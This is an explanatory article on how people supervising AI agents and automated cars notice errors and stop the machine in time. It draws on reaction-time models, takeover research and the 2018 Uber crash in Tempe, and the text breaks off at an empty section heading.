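# Human oversight and stop controls for AI agents under divided attention

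## What it takes to notice an error and stop a machine in time

Human oversight means that a person watches an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots this way, and control-room crews oversee reactors. AI agents are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal using software tools or a robot body. They have brought the same job to people who never trained for it and who often do it while busy with something else. Psychologists use the term "divided attention" for attending to two or more tasks in the same period.

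Suppose a user is writing a report in one window while an agent deletes duplicate files from a shared folder in another. For several minutes the agent deletes only duplicates. Then it mistakes two versions of a contract for copies of one document, deletes the newer version and moves on to the other contracts. No warning appears. The user, halfway through a paragraph, looks over some seconds later and sees a scrolling list of file names that looks much as it did before.

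For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One gave an agent a prompt, did something else and returned only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent (an agent that writes, edits and runs code) worked in the background. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such users have to get the work done and check it at the same time, while the agent produces steps faster than anyone can properly review them.

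Whether the remaining contracts can be saved depends on the intervention time and the time budget. Intervention time runs from the start of the error until the system stops or someone corrects the error. The time budget is the time available before the error does irreversible harm. It may be days if the folder has a recycle bin. If deletion is permanent, the first contract is already gone and the budget for the others is only seconds.

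### Noticing, deciding, moving and system response

Research on car drivers offers a way to divide intervention time into parts. Green's *Driver Reaction Time*, a summary of his 2000 review of braking studies, splits a response into mental processing, movement and the response of the device. In his example, a car is travelling at 55 miles per hour when a pedestrian appears. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car covers about 121 feet, almost half its total stopping distance, before the driver's foot reaches the brake. It covers another 24 feet while the brakes engage and 134 feet while they slow it down, for a total of about 280 feet (85 metres).

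When the machine is an AI agent, it helps to divide the mental part further, into noticing and deciding. Together with moving and system response, that makes four stages, each of which can fail in its own ways.

Noticing time is measured from the moment the error starts, even if the user is looking elsewhere. This differs greatly from a laboratory reaction time, which is measured from a light or tone that the person is waiting for. In the folder scene, some seconds pass before the user looks at the error, and the user may then look at it without recognising that anything is wrong. Green divides noticing further into sensing a shape, recognising what it is and working out what will happen next. A user can see that there are file names on the screen but fail at the other two steps.

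Deciding takes longer when there are more options. Green gives the standard equation for choice reaction time, RT = a + b log₂N, where N is the number of possible signals, each with its own response, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of N adds the same amount of time. A user who must choose between stopping the agent, pausing it, asking it a question and letting it finish is therefore likely to be slower than one who only has to stop it. Doubt about whether something is an error can also delay the decision. Green notes that drivers tend to hesitate when they see a pedestrian or another car break the traffic rules, because they expect the other party to give way. A user may well hesitate in the same way if agents usually correct their own errors.

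Moving means getting a hand, foot or voice to the stop control, which is any means of halting a system, such as a button, a key, a spoken or typed command, or the release of a control the person has been holding. Designers can shorten this stage more directly than the others, because people take less time to reach a target that is closer or larger (Fitts's law). The movement can also fail completely, for example if the agent's window is hidden behind another or the user types "stop" into the report they are writing instead of the agent's window.

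System response is the delay between the stop command and the halt, like a car's braking distance. An agent may finish its current action before it reads the command, or it may have handed the work to another program that keeps running after the agent stops.

In Green's estimates for drivers, perception takes much longer than movement. When a driver is alert and expects to brake, he puts the best reaction time at about 0.7 seconds, of which 0.5 is perception and 0.2 is movement. When something very unusual happens, such as a car crossing the road from the side, perception takes about 1.2 seconds and movement 0.3, so nearly all the extra time is mental. Green warns against applying such numbers outside their original setting, because there is no standard reaction time and it is often impossible to say when the timing should begin. The estimates are also for drivers who are watching the road,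 while the report writer is not watching the agent.

### The chance of stopping in time

These pieces fit into a simple model:

*Chance of stopping in time = (chance of noticing the error) × (chance that noticing, deciding, moving and system response together take no longer than the time budget, given that the user notices).*

Engineers who study reactor accidents use a very similar model. In 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment, a method for estimating how often operators fail at a critical action. Its formula for the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pt is the probability that the action requires more time than is available and Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure. Cognitive failures include failing to notice a problem, misunderstanding the situation, choosing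 the wrong response, carrying out the right response badly and failing to coordinate with other teams. Anyone who wanted to use the simple model for real estimates would have to widen its first term in the same way, because a user can notice an error but fail to stop it by closing the wrong window. The NRC method also treats the time available as uncertain, which suits agents well because the time available to catch a file deletion may be quite different from the time available to catch a payment.

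In a hypothetical example, an agent acts every 2 seconds and the user glances at it every 30 seconds. The user is assumed, for now, to recognise an error at the first glance. It then takes 4 seconds in total for the user to decide and move and for the system to respond. The harm is final 10 seconds after the error begins, so the user must glance at the agent within the first 6 seconds to stop it in time. If the error is equally likely to begin at any point between two glances, the chance of that is 6 in 30, or 20%. Even when the user stops the agent in time, it has had time for at least two more actions after the error began.

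| Change to the example (all numbers invented) | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|
| None: a glance every 30 s, then 4 s to stop | 20% |
| The stop control is 0.4 s faster | about 21% |
| Deciding, moving and system response take no time at all | about 33% |
| The user glances every 15 s | 40% |
| The user glances every 60 s | 10% |
| An alert sounds, and the user notices it within 2 s nine times in ten | at least 90% |

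A quicker button hardly matters here, and even an instantaneous one would leave the user too late two times out of three. The alert does far better because it removes the wait for the next glance: 2 seconds to notice and 4 to act leave 4 to spare. (The figure is "at least" 90% because an ordinary glance may still catch some of the errors whose alert the user misses.)

Making a control a fraction of a second faster helps a lot when the user already notices errors quickly and the time budget is tight, but very little when the user is looking somewhere else. If the alert stays, the user takes the full 2 seconds to notice it, and the time budget shrinks to 5.8 seconds, the stop takes 6 seconds and always comes too late. With a control that is 0.4 seconds faster, the stop takes 5.6 seconds, and the user stops nine errors in ten in time.

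The alert also can't sound unless something detects the error first. If an automatic check catches only half of the agent's errors, the user stops about 90% of that half and 20% of the other half, or roughly 55% overall.

The average intervention time is a poor guide to how often users stop an agent in time. In the first version of the example, the user waits 15 seconds on average for the next glance and then needs 4 more, so the average intervention time is 19 seconds, almost twice the budget. The user still succeeds in one attempt in five. Overlooking failures because the average is within the budget is more dangerous than overlooking these successes. Suppose nine users each stop an agent in 5 seconds and a tenth takes 35. Their average is 8 seconds, within a budget of 10, but one user in ten fails.

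Response times are often right-skewed, meaning that most cluster at the fast end and a long tail stretches towards the slow end. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and report this pattern for takeover times, the time drivers need to resume control of an automated car when prompted. They warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves slower drivers without enough time for evasive action. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear plant crews, raises the same problem with any single figure for the time a task requires, because it can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. To evaluate a stop control, we need to know the share of people who stopped the machine within the time budget, but many studies report only a mean.

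### Why two visual tasks compete

The example has a 30-second gap between glances because the user also has to look at the report. How much two tasks interfere with each other depends on what they have in common, and the best-known account of this is multiple resource theory. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens describes developing the theory in reaction to an older idea that all mental effort draws on one general pool. The theory holds that people have several partly separate pools, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones.

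He distinguishes the pools along four dimensions. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from selecting and carrying out an action. Spatial material uses different resources from verbal material. Hearing uses different resources from sight. Within sight, focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, is separate from ambient vision, which takes in movement and orientation across the whole visual field. Ambient vision lets a driver glance down at the dashboard and still keep the car in its lane.

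Wickens also gives a simple way to score a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks use the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose writing a report is difficult and following an agent's written log is easy. Both tasks involve perceiving and thinking, and both are verbal, visual and dependent on focal vision, so they overlap on all four dimensions and the total is 7. If a warning tone replaces the log, the tasks overlap only in their use of perception, and the total falls to 4.

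Some evidence suggests that scores like these track performance. Wickens describes a driving simulator study with nine conditions, which combined three levels of road difficulty with three ways of presenting a second task. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards, though nine conditions are few for testing a formula. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. Wickens also states that the model can be used to compare arrangements but not to determine whether any of them is safe enough.

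The model did not yet include touch in 2008, and he lists it among the things still to add, but an earlier experiment had already compared it with sight and hearing. Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, in *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (2001), had 32 students direct simulated air traffic on a screen. From time to time the students also had to count fast pulses, presented as flashing circles, beeps in a headset or vibrations on the inner wrists. They kept directing traffic during 37.5% of the beep tasks and 37.1% of the vibration tasks, but only 16.0% of the flashing ones. When they could choose when to start counting, they delayed the visual task by 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 for vibration and 14.7 for sound. They made more errors with flashes than with beeps or vibrations when they counted alongside the air traffic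 work, but not when they only counted.

This supports the idea that a visual task and a tactile one share a person's attention more easily than two visual tasks do, but it does not settle why. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers still disagreed over whether the senses have separate central resources or whether people do better simply because their eyes do not have to travel back and forth. The answer may not matter much for designing a stop control, since either explanation favours a signal that the user can feel or hear. A more important limit of the experiment is that nobody had to discover an unexpected error. The students knew that counting tasks would come, and a red box on the screen announced each one, including the tactile ones. Using separate senses also does not give people unlimited capacity. Wickens notes that even a visual and an auditory task still compete for common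 perceptual resources.

### Complacency and silent failures

When the agent has been right all morning, the user starts to look less often than every 30 seconds. In the example, lengthening the gap between glances to a minute cuts the chance of a timely stop from 20% to 10%. This reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right is called automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which develops a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, finds that definitions generally share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. Both late and missed responses count as failures.

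The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. More reliable automation makes complacency worse. In one experiment that the questionnaire paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

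The word "complacency" implies blame, which may not be deserved. In the example, a user would have to look at the agent every 6 seconds to be sure of stopping it, and nobody does that while writing a report. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the agent do well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. A definition of complacency needs a standard for how often a person should check, and it is hard to say who would set that standard for someone using an agent at a desk. The consequences are the same whether the user was careless or sensible.

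Long stretches of watching also make people slower to respond to an error once they notice it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), a study of eye movements during supervision, describes how automation turns active controllers into passive supervisors, who then have trouble finding the cause of a failure and choosing the right action. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A user who notices the deleted contract may therefore need longer to decide what to do than one who had been clearing the folder by hand.

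How much harm complacency does depends on how the error becomes apparent. A signalled failure is an error that the system or a check reports to the person, while a silent failure produces no alarm, failed check or other signal. If a coding agent writes a faulty function, the failure is signalled when the program crashes, but silent when the function gives wrong results and every test passes. Mitchell and colleagues list silently edited or deleted files among the risks of agents, and the contract in the shared folder is an example.

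In the model, a signalled failure can make the user look back at once, however long they have been looking away. With a silent failure, the user has to find the error unprompted, and it is harder to defend the assumption that one glance is enough. If the user recognises the deletion at only half of the glances that fall in time, the 20% chance drops to 10%. Complacency and silence also make each other worse, because an agent whose errors are silent looks more reliable than it is.

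### What eye tracking records

The model depends heavily on where the user is looking, which researchers can measure. An eye tracker uses cameras, usually with infrared light, to estimate where a person's gaze falls many times a second. Researchers mark out areas of interest, such as the agent's window, and measure fixations, glances and dwell time within them. A fixation is a short period, often a few tenths of a second, in which the gaze rests on nearly the same spot. A glance is one visit to an area, from when the eyes arrive until they leave, and may contain several fixations. Dwell time is the time the gaze spends within an area, either in a single visit or over a whole task.

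These measures let an experimenter estimate parts of the model that would otherwise be guesswork. The intervals between glances show how often the user checks. The time from the start of the error to the first fixation on it distinguishes a user who looked late from one who looked early but acted late. An alert may help the first user, while the second may need a clearer display or an easier decision.

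The eye tracker cannot record whether the user understood. Green observes that drivers run into stopped cars because they fail to notice that the car ahead has stopped. It is hard to judge the motion of something directly in front, and drivers do not expect cars to stand still in the middle of the road. Similarly, a user may read every file name in a log and still miss the deleted contract if nothing about its name looks odd. A long dwell time can mean careful checking, confusion or a wandering mind. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat gaze as evidence of where visual attention goes, and look for signs of evaluation in what people do next, such as running a test that could expose the fault.

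A gaze record can also fail to show that a user noticed something. Ambient vision takes in movement across the whole visual field, so a user can notice a flashing banner at the edge of the screen without ever fixating on it. A user can also notice a sound or vibration, which doesn't affect the gaze record until the eyes move. The record is more reliable for showing that a user missed a silent error buried in text. Reading needs focal vision, so a user whose gaze never came near the line almost certainly did not read it.

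## Drivers asked to take back control of an automated car

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments in which an automated car asks a busy driver to take back control. Most concern conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. A Level 3 car does all the driving within certain limits, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the car reaches one of those limits, for example when lane markings disappear, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has to resume control within a time budget. At Level 2 the car may also steer and brake by itself, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

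A takeover request alerts the driver to the failure, so these experiments show how long the later stages take once an alert has reached someone whose attention was elsewhere. If the driver never responds, the car falls back on a measure such as slowing down. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that several cars doing this at once could cause a traffic jam or a crash.

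### From the request to stable driving

Suppose the driver is reading on a phone while the car approaches two crashed vehicles that block its lane. A tone sounds. The driver looks up at the road and starts to work out what is on it, then puts down the phone, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. After first steering or braking on purpose, the driver needs a few more seconds to change lanes and reach a steady speed. These steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

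Experimenters can time several of these steps separately, including when drivers first move their gaze, look back at the road and put their hands back on the wheel. They most often report takeover time, which Liang and colleagues define as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its range.

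Other researchers measure takeover time to an earlier point. The international standard ends it at "the start of manual driving", which they take to mean the moment when the driver puts both hands on the wheel or presses a button that switches the automation off. Liang and colleagues reject this reading because Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) and Yoon and Ji (2019) found that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes between takeover situations. A study that uses the earlier endpoint will usually report a shorter time. It may also find no difference between an easy situation and a hard one, even if drivers start steering much later in the hard one.

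Studies also differ in when they start timing. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the event that called for a response if there was no request, and they counted a button press as a takeover. Liang and colleagues say they left out studies with other definitions, but the best-known average in their review comes from this mixed set. A difference of a few tenths of a second between two published averages may therefore come from the definitions alone.

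Whichever definition a study uses, takeover time ends before the danger has passed. The driver's first deliberate input only begins the correction, so someone can have a short takeover time and still hit the crashed vehicles.

### Why one average is 2.72 seconds and another 1.14

Liang and colleagues report two average takeover times. The higher one, 2.72 seconds, is more than twice the other and comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose 129 studies had 4,556 participants. Each of the 520 numbers in the data, which Liang and colleagues describe as takeover cases, is the mean or median for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. These group figures range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

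The longest and shortest average response times depend largely on what the experimenters asked people to do. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown to take over and took about 20 seconds on average (Politis and colleagues, 2018). One of the shortest averages, 0.87 seconds, came from De Winter and colleagues (2016), who asked people to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

The lower average, 1.14 seconds, is based on 1,143 individual takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported and Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed in 2019. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues, who calculated the 1.14, must have given more weight to manufacturers with more cases, because with that range an unweighted average of the four means can't be lower than about 1.40. The figure therefore mostly describes the manufacturers that reported the most takeovers.

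Liang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. That is true of these two sets of data, but the simulator itself may not be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues found that realism made little difference: the average was 2.67 seconds on desktop simulators, 2.84 in more realistic cabins, and 2.57 in simulators with a moving platform or in real cars. (Only five of the studies used a real car, so this is a weak test.)

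The drivers' attention and practice probably matter more. People who drive automated cars for a manufacturer are likely to be watching the road and to have taken over many times before, and both made drivers faster in the pooled experiments. Drivers took over 1.00 second faster the second time than the first. The average was 2.14 seconds at Level 2, where drivers have to watch the road, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. For someone who is busy with another task and rarely has to intervene, the slower times are the better guide.

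Neither average shows how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of slides by two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together (a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions). A distraction that adds a second to the average will usually also widen the spread, so the slowest drivers will need more than one extra second.

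### Eyes, hands and mental load

Comparing average takeover times across studies can mislead because the studies differ in so many ways. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the average was 2.40 seconds in conditions without a takeover request and 2.75 seconds in conditions with one. But when a single study tested both, drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with a request. The overall average without a request is probably shorter because those studies mostly put drivers at Level 2, where they were already watching the road.

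Comparisons within studies are therefore the best evidence of how other activities affect takeover time. In these comparisons, holding a device, such as a phone or tablet, added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. The table gives the averages across studies and, in the last column, the result of the model Zhang and colleagues used to separate the factors.

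| Feature of the activity | Mean takeover time with it | Mean without it | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | 3.61 s | 2.54 s | slower |
| Looking at something other than the road | 2.89 s | 2.49 s | slower |
| Working something by hand, such as typing | 2.72 s | 2.74 s | not significant |
| Heavy load on working memory | 2.60 s | 2.78 s | not significant |
| Listening or talking | 2.67 s | 2.75 s | not significant |

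The model has the form ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where T is the mean takeover time. Each x describes one feature of the condition, such as 1 if the driver holds a device and 0 if not, and each b is that feature's weight. Because the features add to ln(T), each one multiplies the takeover time by a constant factor. Holding a phone therefore adds more seconds in situations where drivers are already slow.

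Holding a device lengthens takeover times considerably, while typing adds little. A driver typing on a screen fixed to the dashboard can just let go, but a driver holding a phone has to put it somewhere before that hand is free. The data cannot fully separate the effect of busy eyes from that of busy hands, because most tasks that occupied the hands were also visual. Takeover times were slightly shorter under heavy mental load, but this doesn't show that mental load helps, since the studies that used such tasks differed in other ways.

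Researchers do not agree on how much mental load matters. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 143 papers, write that there is no consensus on the effect of other activities. They think complex tasks slow drivers most, such as a phone call or the 2-back test, in which a person compares each item with the one two steps earlier. They expect less effect from reading, watching a video or resting with closed eyes. The meta-analysis found nearly the opposite. Visual tasks slowed drivers, but memory load did not. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although that figure rests on five studies at most.

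The individual experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate give mixed results on how much a phone conversation slows a takeover. Yoon, Kim and Ji (2019) compared drivers on the phone with drivers watching a video, using seven kinds of takeover request. The phone group was slower with every kind, by 0.09 to 0.31 seconds. Körber and colleagues (2016) compared a phone conversation with no task at all. The conversation changed the mean takeover time by −0.16 to +0.38 seconds, depending on the drivers' age and the traffic. Going from light to dense traffic had a much larger effect, adding 0.9 to 1.0 seconds.

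The dispute is partly about how to label tasks. A phone call can involve listening, speaking, remembering and holding a phone, so one study may count it as mental load and another as a handheld task. In *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by classifying activities by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands.

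Wu and colleagues cite research in which long periods of passive watching lengthened takeover time and a moderate amount of other activity brought it back to normal. An experiment that compares distracted drivers with idle ones may therefore underestimate how much worse distracted drivers perform than fresh, attentive ones.

### Do the hands return before understanding does?

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that a lorry is alongside. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

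Some evidence suggests that drivers reach for the wheel before they understand the scene. Zeeb and colleagues and Yoon and Ji found that drivers' hands returned to the wheel little later in complicated situations than in simpler ones, though a delay would be expected if drivers waited until they understood what was happening. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers 7 seconds to take over. The drivers made their first input after 2.89 seconds on average, but the researchers judged the drivers' situation awareness to be low.

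A more recent experiment suggests that distraction can affect how people drive more clearly than it affects when they react. Most experimenters assign each driver a single task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, let 32 people in a simulator choose freely among several activities in some trials and gave them one task in others. When drivers could choose, they usually did not look at the traffic in the 20 seconds before the request (a median of zero fixations, compared with one for an assigned task). They also rated their own readiness lower, at 52 out of 100 compared with 62 for an assigned task, even though they trusted the car more.

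Wang and colleagues then looked at how a driver's absorption in other activities related to the takeover that followed. Its relation to collisions and to sharp sideways movements of the car depended on whether the driver had chosen the activities. They found no such difference for reaction time, so an experiment that recorded only reaction times would have missed the effect of choice.

The result needs some caution because the researchers tested the differences in gaze and ratings as if every trial were independent. The size of the test statistics implies more than 400 trials, all from the same 32 people, so the test makes chance differences look more certain than they are. The experiment also did not measure when drivers understood the scene. Researchers could measure this by freezing the simulation at different points after the request and asking drivers what is around them, although the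 interruption would disturb the takeover.

Current evidence makes it plausible that drivers take the controls before they understand the situation, but it does not show how long understanding takes to catch up. This possible delay makes a short takeover time a poor goal by itself. Liang and colleagues report that drivers under time pressure take over sooner but also tend to overreact.

### How much time to give the driver

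Liang and colleagues propose a simple rule for designers:

*Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.*

The buffer is the time left to deal with the situation after the driver's first input. Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. On these figures, drivers need less than a third of the budget to start acting and the rest to deal with the situation.

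Researchers often use a time budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers. In an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), the shortest buffer that kept collisions within the limit they had set was 4 seconds, which would leave 3 seconds of that budget for the takeover. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) found that drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were old. With a 4-second buffer, the average driver in either group would have been too late, even though both averages are well under 7 seconds.

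That comparison may be too harsh, because the drivers who had been reading were not in an urgent situation and may have been slow only because they had time. Drivers tend to use the time they are given. In within-study comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time, about as much as holding a device did. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that distinguishes what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do.

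A car that adapts the time budget to the driver, as Liang and colleagues recommend, has to predict the takeover time to set the budget, but the takeover time depends partly on the budget. Drivers may respond slowly because they have 15 seconds, even if they need less time.

Liang and colleagues also suggest that the outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. With a longer one, they have time to understand the scene, and the outcome improves up to a peak. Beyond the peak, extra time doesn't make the takeover much safer but does make it less efficient and less comfortable, so the overall outcome slowly gets worse. They drew the curve by hand as a hypothesis, without fitting it to data, and describe experiments that could test it.

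The rising half of the curve has more support than the falling half. Of the 11 studies of time budgets that the review tabulates, eight recommend a budget at least as long as the longest they tested, so they cannot show where more time starts to do harm. The clearest exception is an experiment by Wan and Wu (2018), who tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. However, Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

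Liang and colleagues' curve falls because they count efficiency and the driver's experience as well as safety. If only safety counted, they expect it would level off. A long time budget could still become dangerous if drivers take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which Huang and Pitts (2022) warn may happen.

The right amount of time to give the driver also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A car has to work within such limits because it keeps moving towards the obstacle while it waits for the driver. An AI agent can sometimes stop and wait, and then a slow answer delays the work but does no damage.

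### What gaze predicts

A car that adapts its time budget needs a way to assess how ready the driver is, and a camera pointed at the driver's eyes is an obvious candidate. Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about how well this works. They describe signals of visual attention in their text as consistently validated and ready for use, but rate the same signals in their table of possible predictors as "emerging", which they define as lacking a clear scientific consensus.

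*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eye movements in the 5 seconds before a takeover request predict how quickly drivers respond. The 42 participants sat in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h and either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. The car gave them 5 seconds (about 139 metres) to take over, either before a motorway exit or at a point where nothing was happening. They took over by pressing a touchscreen button, so the experiment did not measure steering or braking.

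The kind of activity affected the drivers' pupil size and the length of their fixations and saccades (the quick eye movements between fixations), but it had no detectable effect on reaction time. However, a score combining the three eye measures was associated with reaction time. This score was also the most useful input to a machine-learning model that sorted responses by speed, with 29.4% of the total contribution. The model classified 81.8% of the test trials correctly.

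That accuracy rests on only about 22 trials. The model got 18 of them right, so one trial either way would change the accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. After discarding faulty recordings and abnormal responses, the researchers had 108 trials from 27 people, and they set aside a fifth for the test. They seem to have split the data by trial and not by person. If so, the model may have learned which people were fast, and it could do worse with a new driver. A system in a real car would also have to cope with drivers like the 15 whose data the researchers left out.

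Eye tracking can also show how a driver moves between activities. In several of the models Wang and colleagues built from their 32 drivers, the time of the driver's last switch between activities was an important predictor of takeover performance. The number of switches and the number of different activities also helped predict it. A car could use this information to warn a restless driver earlier, although switching may predict slow or clumsy takeovers without causing them.

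After the request, gaze can show whether the driver has looked at the things that matter. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator used with 20 people. A camera estimates where on the screens the driver is looking, and software identifies the object at that point. The researchers then compare what the driver looked at with what a supervisor thinks the driver should have looked at. A driver who stares at the car ahead and never checks the next lane would do badly on this measure, despite watching the road the whole time.

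In one scenario, the car issues a takeover request when it is 5 seconds from hitting the vehicle in front, and it hands over control 4.5 seconds later. If the driver has not looked at the road by then, the car keeps control and brakes. Withholding control from a driver who hasn't looked is safer than treating a glance at the road as proof that the driver is ready.

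## The Tempe crash and supervisors who get no warning

In most takeover experiments, drivers hear a tone and have several seconds to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the person supervising an automated test car heard an alert a fifth of a second before the car hit a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it. She died at the scene.

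The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash. Uber required the car's operator to watch the road, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

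### The last six seconds

| Time before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; label: vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | Label: unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object; predicted path alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane | Still looking down |
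| 2.6 s | Label: bicycle, at first standing still, then riding along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; no room left to steer around it; a one-second hold on braking begins | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Hold continues | Looks up at the road |
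| 0.2 s | Hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | System disengages | Steers left, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

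Uber delayed emergency braking deliberately and told investigators that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The design therefore relied on the operator to deal with the worst emergencies, but the software gave her no audible warning when the one-second delay began.

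Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. That is only one response, with no pedestrian in the road, but it shows that she could react to a signal. Before the crash, she also started to steer about a second after she looked up. Of the four stages of an intervention, noticing accounted for most of the delay.

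### Could anyone have stopped the car?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The shorter estimate starts when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. The investigators found that the operator could have stopped in time from there by applying the brakes fully within 1.9 seconds.

That estimate looks cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the time the car needs to stop, 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. At 44 mph and with the braking force that police measured, the car needs about 70 feet to stop, which would have left the operator about 2.7 seconds before she had to brake. (This ignores the short delay while the brakes reach full force.)

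Darkness doesn't explain the late response either. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car towards the site at night and could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a driver at full speed would probably have noticed Herzberg later. Even so, 637 feet is more than twice the 243 feet that remained after the curve.

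A better alarm would have needed a system that detected the danger, and Uber's software did not calculate a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have been a second check, but Uber switched them off while its system was driving because its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands from the two systems.

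Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

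The warning alone might not have been enough, because it would have left the operator little more than a second to look up and brake fully. Most distracted drivers in takeover experiments need longer than that. Automatic braking would have been a better safeguard in this case.

### A record of her glances

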